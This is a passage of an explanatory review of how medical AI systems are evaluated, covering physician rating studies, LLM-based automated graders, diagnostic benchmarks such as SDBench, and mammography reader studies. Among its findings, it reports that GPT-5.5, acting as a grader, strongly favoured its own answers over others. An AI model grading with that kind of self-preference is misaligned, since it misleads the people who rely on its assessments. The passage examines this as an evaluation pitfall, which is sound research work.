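University researchers led the study and specified the analysis in advance, but OpenEvidence supplied the questions from its own users and sent out the surveys. About half of the raters had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised its style. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among raters without an account, and its win difference for accuracy fell to 14.1 points on questions from another source. Both results suggest that the study design favoured OpenEvidence somewhat, but it stayed ahead in both. NOHARM, whose cases did not come from a vendor, provides some independent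 support, as the four clinical tools it tested made fewer severe errors than the general models.

The ratings are rather weak evidence about accuracy. The median submission took 127 seconds, barely enough time to read two answers and too little to check them against the literature. When two physicians judged the same pair of answers, their kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 for ease of checking. This agreement is not much better than in the MYCIN study, where kappa was 0.18. No doctor wrote any of the answers, so there was no human baseline. The comparison ranks four products but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough.

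### Whether longer answers win because they are longer

GPT-5.5 came last in that comparison, and its answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its pairings. When Feng and colleagues separated the comparisons by length, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy and completeness when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 might therefore have placed higher if it had written more. Length does not explain why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, though, because all three wrote answers of similar length. Length also had little effect on ratings of source quality.

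A longer answer may win because it contains more useful advice, or because it looks more thorough. The June comparison didn't vary length while keeping the content the same, so it can't separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by reducing the recall score of answers that ran longer than the experts' longest reference answer. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.99), so excessive length did not explain the leading systems' advantage.

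They also told the models to give complete answers in either 200 or 500 words. This raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the clinical tools, which probably already had their own instructions. A general model's score therefore depends partly on how the researchers word the request, so doctors need the same instructions for a fair comparison. Wu and colleagues gave their physicians nearly the same ones.

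### How researchers validate an automated grader

Doctors can't regrade answers from every new model, so many researchers now use a language model to do the grading. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria for each health conversation, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. A successor, HealthBench Professional, applies the method to real chats between clinicians and AI. In NOHARM, one model picks out the actions in an answer and matches them to the benchmark's list, then another checks the result for errors.

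An automated grader like this also needs to be validated. Researchers usually have several physicians grade a sample of answers independently and measure how well they agree with one another. They then check whether the grader agrees with the physicians as well as the physicians agree with each other. On 1,410 labels in NOHARM, the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.784 between physicians and 0.804 between the grader and the physicians. Wu and colleagues concluded that the grader was about as reliable as an additional physician.

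This kappa is far higher than the values for the MYCIN and OpenEvidence ratings because the task is much easier. Physicians only had to say whether an answer contained a given action, since the action's appropriateness had already been decided. The high kappa therefore does not validate the list of actions. The evidence for the list is the agreement among the physicians who rated the actions. On actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, their three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. HealthBench's criteria leave more room for judgment, so even a grader that perfectly matched one of its physicians would often disagree with another.

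### PrecepTron and the limits of rubrics

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested automated graders against 9,217 physician scores. Eleven physicians had given these scores to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models, mostly in earlier published studies. Three leading models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. A model's grade counted as agreeing with a physician's if the two differed by at most one point on a five-point scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

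| Task | Agreement between physicians | Best general model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnosis in emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions on tests and treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

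The last column overstates how well models agree with physicians because it shows the best grader for each task, chosen after the results were known. On the 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed only about 30% of the time. A researcher without physician scores would not have known which model to choose. Correcting for a model's general strictness would not help either, because Claude was much harsher than the physicians on the difficult published cases (an average score of 71% against 88%) but more lenient on the emergency cases (82% against 78%).

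Buckley and colleagues responded by training PrecepTron, a smaller open model, on physicians' scores from between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks, though it reached only 61% agreement on the 19-point rubric. On the emergency cases, training raised its percentage agreement but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without any new grading by doctors. This shows that it had learned how those physicians scored, including any biases they had, but it is not independent evidence that the original scores were right.

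An automated grader let the team run an experiment that physicians would have taken far too long to grade. The team gave GPT-5 only the opening words of each case and graded its answers as usual. In 50 difficult cases published after its training data ended, GPT-5 saw about 40 words and included the right diagnosis in a list of ten 42% of the time, ranking it first 12% of the time. With a similar amount of text, it earned at least 80% of the available points on four of five questions about tests and treatment, partly because the questions themselves revealed important details.

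These results cast doubt on the rubrics as much as on the model. If a model can score well before it has read the examination findings or the test results, the score is a poor measure of whether it can use them. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward typical answers to typical presentations. They recommend releasing information gradually and giving credit when a model revises its first impression appropriately.

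### Grading against published guidelines

Writing a rubric for every case is slow, and guidelines change. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026), a study by Google in partnership with the publisher BMJ, automated the writing of rubrics. A language model turned 436 entries in BMJ's clinical reference work into decision trees, and then into patient cases with grading criteria. The main set has 3,200 cases. When BMJ revises an entry, the method can produce new cases to test whether a model's answers reflect the revision. A second language model grades each plan proposed for a case on a four-point scale from "major deviation" to "adherent".

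Nine primary care physicians supplied the human baseline on 200 of the cases, with one physician per case. Their plans were adherent in 50.5% of cases at first, and in 70.0% after they had read an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. The gain was largest on specialist cases, where adherence rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. No group of physicians took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

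Only 2% of the physicians' unaided plans were major deviations, and most of the others had left something out, so the 50.5% does not mean that the physicians were wrong half the time. More than half of the cases fell outside ordinary primary care. Bergamaschi and colleagues also point out that doctors write short notes, put off some tests until a later visit and ration referrals, while a language model can easily list every textbook test. Their grading criteria penalise omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests, which gives a checklist-style plan an advantage.

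The advantage comes from the extra clinical actions rather than the extra words. When the team changed a plan's length but kept its clinical actions the same, the grade stayed the same in at least 95% of cases. So a grader can be largely unaffected by padding and still give higher grades to plans that order too much.

The grader matched physicians' grades exactly on 178 of 200 plans (89%). If about four in five plans were adherent, chance alone would produce agreement on roughly two-thirds of all plans, and 89% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.7. But the team had adjusted the grader using the same 200 cases, which tends to make agreement look higher than it would be on new cases. Physicians had rated only one of the 200 plans a major deviation, so the grader has had almost no testing on dangerous advice. All 200 plans were written by AI, and nobody had checked the grader on plans written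 by doctors, which it graded for the human baseline. Bergamaschi and colleagues call for independent validation on both dangerous advice and doctors' plans.

### When automated graders and doctors rank systems differently

A grader can agree with physicians on most answers and still rank the systems in the wrong order, for example if its few errors all favour the same model. Feng and colleagues checked for this by having the three general models repeat the physicians' comparisons. The models generally ranked OpenEvidence first, as the physicians did, but ordered the other systems quite differently. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 when they are identical, 0 when half of the pairs are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Averaged over the five dimensions, tau between the model's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27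 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three graders did not improve agreement (−0.07).

These correlations exaggerate the graders' disagreement with the physicians. Four systems form only six pairs, and the physicians saw almost no difference in accuracy between Claude and Gemini, so a grader could easily have reversed that pair by chance. GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers is harder to attribute to chance, because the physicians ranked it last on every dimension. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent self-preference in the three models they tested, which included the older GPT-5. Self-preference seems to vary with the model and the task, so it needs checking each time.

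Doctors and automated graders may also value different things. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, tested Healink, their own system for answering patients' questions after treatment, on 400 real questions from clinics in China. An automated grader split the doctor's original reply into separate points and scored Healink's answer by the share it covered:

score = 10 × (points covered / points in the doctor's reply), rounded to a whole number from 1 to 10

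Sixteen physicians also rated answers to 85 questions without knowing who wrote each answer. Guan and colleagues report that the automated graders gave higher scores to fluent answers with broad coverage, while the physicians cared most about safety, brevity and practical advice. The formula helps explain the difference because it doesn't penalise extra points unless they are unsafe or contradict the facts. An answer that covers all five points in a doctor's reply scores 10, even if it adds twenty more.

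## Diagnosis of cases whose answer is known

A diagnosis can often be checked against a biopsy, blood test or autopsy that eventually showed what the patient had, whereas raters can only give their opinion of a treatment plan. Researchers can give a program the patient's record as it stood before the diagnosis was known and check whether it names the right disease. This removes much of the disagreement that troubled the MYCIN team. Somebody still has to judge near misses, such as an answer of "lymphoma" when the patient had a particular kind of lymphoma.

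### Case conferences and the first diagnostic programs

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, trace this method to a 1959 article in *Science* by Robert Ledley and the radiologist Lee Lusted. Ledley and Lusted described how a computer might use logic to find the diseases that fit a patient's symptoms and probability theory to rank them. They also proposed testing such machines on complex written cases. The clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where an expert reasons through a real, puzzling case before learning the answer, became the usual source of cases.

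In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested four diagnostic programs for internal medicine, including a descendant of the expert system INTERNIST-1, on 105 difficult cases based on real patients. They listed the correct diagnosis in between 52% and 71% of cases, depending on the program. The programs suggested fewer than half of the other diagnoses that experts thought worth considering, but added about two relevant ones per case that the experts had missed.

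No doctors took the same test. Brodeur and colleagues think researchers could reasonably leave out a human baseline when programs performed poorly, but that one is necessary now that language models have improved.

### o1 on written cases

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, an OpenAI model released in late 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. Five of their six experiments used written cases and an early version of the model, o1-preview.

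The first test used 143 case conferences published between 2021 and September 2024. o1-preview's first suggestion was correct in 52% of them, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting suggestions that were very close or potentially helpful raises the figure to 97.9%. On 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview listed an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6%, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. It also did better than an earlier group of physicians on a subset of 101 cases.

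The model then chose the next test to order in 136 of the cases. Two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% and unhelpful in 1.5%. They agreed on 87% of their marks, but kappa was 0.26 because nearly every choice received the top mark.

The second experiment used 20 virtual patients written for teaching. Each came in four stages, from the first complaint to the test results, which made 80 write-ups. Physicians scored them on a 10-point scale for how well they documented the reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of the 80, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) and 16 of 72 for residents. A doctor who reasons well but writes little down would score badly on this scale.

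The same experiment included a measure closer to patient safety, how often diagnoses too dangerous to overlook were identified. The model's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of the doctors or GPT-4. With only 18 usable cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Two more experiments repeated earlier studies in which some physicians had used GPT-4 and others only conventional references. One tested treatment decisions in five cases, using scoring rubrics that 25 experts had helped develop. The other used six of Berner's cases, which have never been made public.

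| Median score | Five treatment cases | Six diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with conventional references | 34% | 74% |

A statistical model that allowed for differences between cases estimated o1-preview's lead over the last group at 48.4 percentage points on the treatment cases (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5). On the diagnostic cases the lead was 20.2 points, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9 (p = 0.055), so the data are compatible with anything from no lead to a very large one. o1-preview answered each diagnostic case once, so the comparison includes six of its answers.

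The treatment result has stronger statistical support, but the model's lead may be overstated. The physicians' scores came from the earlier study, and the new markers saw only o1-preview's answers, so they could not be blinded. If they marked more leniently than the earlier markers, the lead would look too large. The rubrics may also reward standard answers, as Buckley and colleagues suggested of similar rubrics.

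The last written test used five primary care scenarios in which 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The model's estimates were similar to GPT-4's and varied much less than the clinicians'. Its clearest advantage was in estimating the probability of heart disease after a test.

### Second opinions in an emergency department

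The sixth experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each read the records as they stood at three moments and listed up to five possible diagnoses each time. Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

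| Exact or very close diagnosis listed | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| At admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two physicians 42 and 38. The physicians gained more than o1 from the additional information, and by admission o1 was two patients ahead of the first physician. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, the third. At admission the two physicians differed by 9 percentage points, more than three times the gap between o1 and the better physician. Two physicians are too few to represent emergency care, and neither was an emergency physician.

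The raters gave the same score to 54% of the lists, and their kappa was 0.51. That kappa must include partial credit for near misses, since 54% exact agreement on a scale with several levels would otherwise produce a lower value. It is well above the 0.18 in the MYCIN study, as one would expect when raters know the answer. But agreement was only moderate, so a different pair of raters might have changed the results by a few patients, which would matter more for a lead of two patients than for a lead of nine.

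Brodeur and colleagues also asked the raters to guess whether each list came from a human or an AI. One rater answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. The team concluded that the blinding had worked, and for most lists it clearly did. But the first rater was right in more than nine in ten of the guesses they made, which covered 16.4% of the lists. This rater apparently recognised the source of about one list in seven, which is too few to explain the whole result at triage but could have slightly raised either side's score.

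### From "superhuman" to "outperformed"

The study's preprint had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment". Its results on Berner's six cases were the same as in the later version, including the p value of 0.055, so its data did not support the claim about every experiment.

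The results changed little before publication. The emergency experiment shrank from 79 patients to 76, which raised o1's score at triage from 65.8% to 67.1% and the physicians' scores by similar amounts. The team also collected three answers to each treatment case instead of one, and the model's median rose from 86% to 89%.

The wording changed much more. "Superhuman" was removed from the title and text, and the emergency results now separate significant differences from nominal ones. The *Science* version also acknowledges that o1 did not clearly improve on earlier models in spotting dangerous diagnoses or solving Berner's cases. Its abstract still says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which matches most of the raw scores but is not fully supported by the statistics.

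### Cases revealed step by step

In all these evaluations, someone else had already chosen the questions to ask the patient and the tests to run. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) left those decisions to the participants. The Microsoft team turned 304 case conferences from 2017 to 2025 into a benchmark called SDBench. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and the participant, human or AI, can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis.

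A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the participant asks for it. When the participant commits to a diagnosis, a second language model compares it with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests at US prices, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor.

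The team's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks tests that would distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and a fifth checks the work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered toxins available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and got the diagnosis right for $795.

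Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, as a human baseline. The doctors solved 19.9% of the cases they attempted, and the best doctor solved 41%. MAI-DxO solved 79.9% in one low-cost configuration and 85.5% when several panels worked in parallel. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304, but the AI systems did slightly better on the newest cases, so the difference in cases does not explain the gap.

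The automated judge did not create the gap between the system and the doctors. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from the doctors, and disagreed with the judge on five. They thought the judge had been too strict in four of those five.

*Science* published a revised version of the study in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) described MAI-DxO as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it solved 83% of the complex cases. Physicians solved 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. A Chinese technology column, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), gives the estimated costs.

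| Version and participant | Cases solved | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025: o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025: MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2026: doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026: GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026: MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026: MAI-DxO with a budget limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

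Most of the lead over doctors comes from the underlying language model. The panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which was not a significant gain, and GPT-5's by 4.3 points. The panel mainly helps by ordering far less testing for about the same accuracy. Without a budget limit, it still spent more than the doctors who had references.

### How the choice of doctors changes the gap

In Microsoft's figures, changing one rule to allow references cut MAI-DxO's lead over doctors from 61 percentage points to 47. The system went from almost four times as accurate as the doctors to a little over twice as accurate.

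Nori and colleagues had good reason for the original ban, because the published cases are online and a doctor with a search engine might have found the answer. They also wanted to keep the doctors away from AI-generated summaries. But the ban stopped doctors from reading, consulting colleagues or asking a language model, all of which they can do when a case baffles them at work. A score without references measures what doctors can do from memory, which is a poor guide to what they would do for a patient.

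Specialty probably matters at least as much. Of the 21 doctors in the 2025 study, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who then orders the decisive tests. In the benchmark, one person had to do both jobs. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether it would be fairer to compare the system with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The answer depends on what the system would replace. Their comparison with individual generalists is relevant to a remote clinic that has only one doctor, but is of little use to the management of a large hospital.

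Another AI system, MIRA, was compared with specialists, and its lead was much smaller than that of Microsoft's system. MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 matched cases, compared with 78.1% for four specialists. The difference of about 30 cases is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of cases alone. But four specialists are a small sample of their profession, and a stronger four might have closed part of the gap. The cases and the system also differed from Microsoft's, so the smaller lead can't be attributed entirely to the doctors being specialists.

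Time pressure may also have held the doctors back. Microsoft set no time limit but asked its doctors to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. The experts who discuss these cases at the original conferences can prepare beforehand. Nobody has reported how the 21 doctors would have done with an hour per case and a colleague to talk to, so the size of this effect is unknown.

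### Rare cases and missing healthy patients

Journals publish case conferences because the cases are unusual and instructive. The 2026 version of SDBench added 325 emergency cases that were more typical, to test how much this matters. MAI-DxO solved 80% of them and physicians 47%. The system did about equally well on both sets, but doctors did better on the typical cases, so its lead there was 33 percentage points, compared with 47 on the journal cases when doctors had references. Rare diseases therefore seem to widen the gap mainly by making the test harder for doctors.

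The ordinary cases still differ somewhat from those a doctor meets. The benchmark's website, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), describes its hospital records as similar in form to discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries after making a diagnosis, and tend to keep the findings that support it and leave out the false leads. Brodeur and colleagues raise a similar concern about written cases in general, because clinicians have cleaned them up for teaching. Their emergency experiment avoided this problem by using the raw record as it stood at each moment.

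Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients in the 304 journal cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false positives. A program that suggests a rare disease for every patient could do very well on such a test. In a clinic, where most tired patients have no serious disease, it would send many people for needless scans and biopsies.

### Simulated patients and text

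A simulated patient needs an answer to every question, including those the original doctors never asked. At first, the gatekeeper replied that such results were not available. Participants could tell from this that they were on the wrong track, so the team had the gatekeeper invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, including some it had invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis. This is fairly reassuring, though the true leak rate could still be about 0.6%. The doctors using the gatekeeper made about 14 requests per case, so a 0.6% rate would mean a leak in roughly one case in 13. The AI systems used the same gatekeeper, so a leak could have helped either group.

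The invented test results may also mislead less often than real ones, because the gatekeeper has the final diagnosis and is meant to keep its answers consistent with the case. Real tests sometimes miss a disease or show a harmless abnormality that suggests the wrong diagnosis. If such results are rarer in the benchmark, it makes diagnosis easier than it is in practice. This would most help the participant who orders the most tests, and o3 on its own ordered far more expensive testing than the doctors did.

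Both studies also presented patients only as text. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors use much other information, such as how distressed a patient sounds and what a scan looks like. A doctor in the emergency department can see that someone is grey and sweating before reading the record. Withholding this information from both sides makes the test equal, but it deprives doctors of something they are trained to use. The results support a claim about reading records, which may be nearly all that a system working alongside a doctor needs to do.

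### Answers in the training data

A language model's training data may include published cases, so the model could repeat a correct answer without any diagnostic skill. This is called contamination, and it is a problem for a method that relies on famous published cases. In the 2025 study, it could also have made the rules unfair to the doctors, because Microsoft stopped them from looking up answers that might have been in the models' training data.

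Brodeur and colleagues compared cases from before and after October 2023, when o1-preview's main training data ended. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 87 of 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (73.5%), a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59). With so few newer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +23 points, so the comparison can't rule out a substantial benefit from memory. The result on newer cases is more informative on its own, because the model did well on them even though it could not have learned their answers in its main training.

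Nori and colleagues hid the 56 newest cases from their developers until the methods were final. This guards against contamination and against a design that happens to suit the development cases. The system did about as well on the hidden cases as on the rest. The preprint describes the hidden cases in one place as "provably outside the training corpora", but elsewhere states only that most appeared after the models' training data ended. The protection against contamination also weakens with time, since a case published in 2024 may be in the training data of a model released in 2026.

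Unpublished cases offer better protection against memorization. Berner's six would be ideal if there were more of them. o1 still outperformed both physicians on the 76 private emergency records from Boston. Together, these checks make it unlikely that memorization explains most of the models' performance, although it may have raised some scores on the published cases.

### The right diagnosis and the right care

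A correct diagnosis matters because it can lead to better treatment, but these studies mostly assume that it does. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs attention first, who can go home and what to do immediately. A doctor can give oxygen and fluids to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure before knowing the cause. If a list of five diagnoses includes the right one and four that call for different treatment, the doctor still has to choose among them.

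The scores also give every diagnosis equal weight. Missing a heart attack lowers the score as much as missing a slow-growing harmless tumour, although only the heart attack may kill the patient that night. In the 20 teaching cases, the team did count dangerous diagnoses separately, and on that count the model no longer had a clear lead over doctors. SDBench includes the price of tests but not their risks, the patient's discomfort or the days spent waiting for results, even though a cheap biopsy can do more harm than an expensive scan.

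A program that diagnoses better also doesn't necessarily help the doctors who use it diagnose better. On Berner's six cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by doctors without it. Trials of assisted doctors examine this problem directly.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The patients would replace the gatekeeper, and some may forget things, misunderstand questions or have no serious illness. Comparing assessments would not show whether the patients fared any better.

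## Reader studies in medical imaging

The written cases above left out images, which most authorised AI devices are built to interpret. Researchers usually test such a device with a reader study, in which several clinicians and the device interpret the same scans without access to the answers.

Each clinician works alone. For every scan they typically give a suspicion score, often from 1 to 100, and a decision, such as whether to call the patient back for tests. The scores are used to calculate each reader's AUC, and the decisions are used to calculate sensitivity and specificity. Scores and decisions can improve independently. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI help modestly raised readers' AUC but did not significantly change the accuracy of their decisions.

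The reference standard is usually a biopsy for patients with a suspicious scan and follow-up for everyone else. In breast screening, for example, a woman counts as healthy if she stays free of cancer until her next mammogram. Neither method works well for some findings, such as a faint pneumonia on a chest X-ray, so researchers have a panel of specialists read each scan independently and then settle their disagreements. Panel members should not also be readers in the study, because they would be scored against a standard they helped set.

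### Why both readers and cases count as samples

Anyone buying a program wants to know how it would compare with other radiologists on other patients. The significance test in the MYCIN study allowed for the luck of which specialists took part, but not for the luck of which patients did. A multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes the version that Obuchowski and Rockette devised, which splits each reader's AUC into five parts:

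AUC of reader j with method i = overall mean + effect of method i + skill of reader j + reader j's own response to method i + error from the cases

A reader study might compare reading scans with and without AI. The errors in the estimated AUCs are correlated because everyone reads the same scans, so an unusually hard set lowers all the AUCs together. Statisticians estimate the size of these errors by recalculating each AUC many times with some scans left out or redrawn. Older software could not do this for several readers. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* describes a program built for a single reader, whose users had to pool everyone's scores as if one person had given them.

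When researchers compare one program with the average of several readers, and the luck of the cases affects the program about as much as it affects a reader, the model reduces to:

variance of the gap = A/R + (1 + 1/R) × B

R is the number of readers and A is the variance in skill between them. B is the variance that the choice of cases adds to one reader's AUC, excluding the part all readers share. In an invented study with five readers, A might be 0.0016 and B 0.00054. The variance is then 0.00032 + 0.00065 = 0.00097, which gives a standard error of 0.031. If the program's AUC is 0.055 above the readers' average, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.116, so the readers may be as good as the program.

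An analysis that ignored the differences in skill would drop the first term. The standard error would fall to 0.025, and the interval would run from 0.005 to 0.105. The program would then be significantly better, but the result would apply only to those five people.

Raising the number of readers from five to 20 reduces the standard error to 0.025. Doubling the number of cases does the same, because it halves B. With the original number of cases, adding readers cannot reduce the standard error below 0.023.

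### Non-inferiority margins

Often a program doesn't need to beat radiologists, because it would be useful if it did about as well and saved them time. A result of "no significant difference" can't establish that, since any study will produce one if it is small enough. Researchers instead choose a margin in advance, the largest loss they would accept, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies above it. Here are four invented results with a margin of 5 percentage points:

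| Program's sensitivity minus readers' | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to +1 | Non-inferior |
| −1 | −7 to +5 | Inconclusive |
| −3 | −4 to −2 | Non-inferior, although worse |
| +3 | +1 to +5 | Superior |

The third row surprises people because the program counts as non-inferior even though it is definitely worse than the readers. The difference is smaller than the researchers had agreed to tolerate. "Non-inferior" therefore means little unless you know the margin and its effect on patients.

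### The 2020 mammography study

Probably the best-known study of this kind is *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, which McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues at Google and several hospitals published in 2020. They first compared their program with the decisions radiologists had already made in the clinic, for 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. The program's sensitivity was 2.7 percentage points higher than the first reader's in the UK and 9.4 points higher than the radiologists' in the US. Its specificity was higher by 1.2 and 5.7 points, respectively.

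Six US radiologists then read 500 of the American mammograms, about a quarter of them from women with cancer. They could see the woman's age, history and any earlier mammograms, while the program had only the current images. The program's AUC was 0.740 and the radiologists' average was 0.625, a gap of 0.115 (95% confidence interval 0.055 to 0.175). Both figures look low partly because the team counted cancers diagnosed up to 27 months later, some of which may have been invisible at the time.

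Haibe-Kains and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that the team had not released its code and had described its methods in too little detail for anyone to rebuild the program. The data were also narrow, since all the American women came from one medical centre and most of the images in the study came from one manufacturer's machines.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version of the program on 115,973 women from five UK screening services, with machines from three manufacturers. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%, which was non-inferior under a margin of 5 percentage points. The program flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the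 first reader did, and about 1,000 more women without cancer. Five extra false alarms per extra cancer may well be acceptable, but a non-inferiority test doesn't establish whether they are.

### Cancers that nobody looked for

The program's sensitivity of 54.1% looks poor for one meant to match radiologists because of how the team decided who had cancer. In ordinary screening, women have a biopsy only if the readers recall them. If researchers count only the cancers that those biopsies confirm, they leave out the ones the readers missed, and they record a false alarm when the program flags one of these. This problem is called partial verification.

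Kelly and colleagues dealt with it by following every woman for 39 months, long enough to include the next round of screening. Their figures show how much this changes the result:

| When doctors found the cancer | Number of women | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings, usually from symptoms | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening, three years later | 789 | 25.1% |
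| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A study without follow-up would have reported only the first row. It would also have given the clinic's double reading a perfect score, because the women in that row were selected using that reading.

Follow-up also has a weakness, because some of the later cancers had not formed or could not be seen at the first screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who developed cancer between screenings and could see signs of it in only 37 (31.1%). On that evidence, flagging a quarter of such cancers is closer to the achievable maximum than it seems.

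But the program did not always flag the right spot. Among women whose cancers appeared between screenings and whom the program correctly flagged, its mark matched the precise lesion in 58.1%. The other flags also counted as correct, though they might have sent doctors to look in the wrong place. Researchers can account for this by scoring the location of the mark as well as the decision to flag, as Kelly and colleagues did.

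For diseases with a safe confirmatory test, researchers can also correct for partial verification by testing a random sample of the people whom everyone cleared and scaling up what they find.

### What happens when a panel can overrule the program

UK screening services have two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, or in some services if either wants to recall the woman, a panel makes the final decision, a step called arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested Google's program as the second reader for 45,602 women at two London centres. They took the first and second readers' verdicts from the clinic's records and recruited 22 readers for the arbitration, who worked in pairs and made 8,732 decisions across the study's two arms.

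| Share of cancers flagged | Two human readers: before / after arbitration | One reader and AI: before / after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening (352) | 100% / 92.6% | 99.1% / 92.3% |
| Found between screenings (136) | 15.4% / 5.9% | 32.4% / 8.8% |
| Found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% / 5.5% | 34.0% / 8.1% |
| All (723) | 55.7% / 48.0% | 65.4% / 49.2% |

The AI arm's lead fell from almost 10 points before arbitration to 1.2 points afterwards (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2), because the pairs had rejected most of the early warnings. A hospital that relied on the program's results from reading alone would have expected far more additional cancers than its panels would act on.

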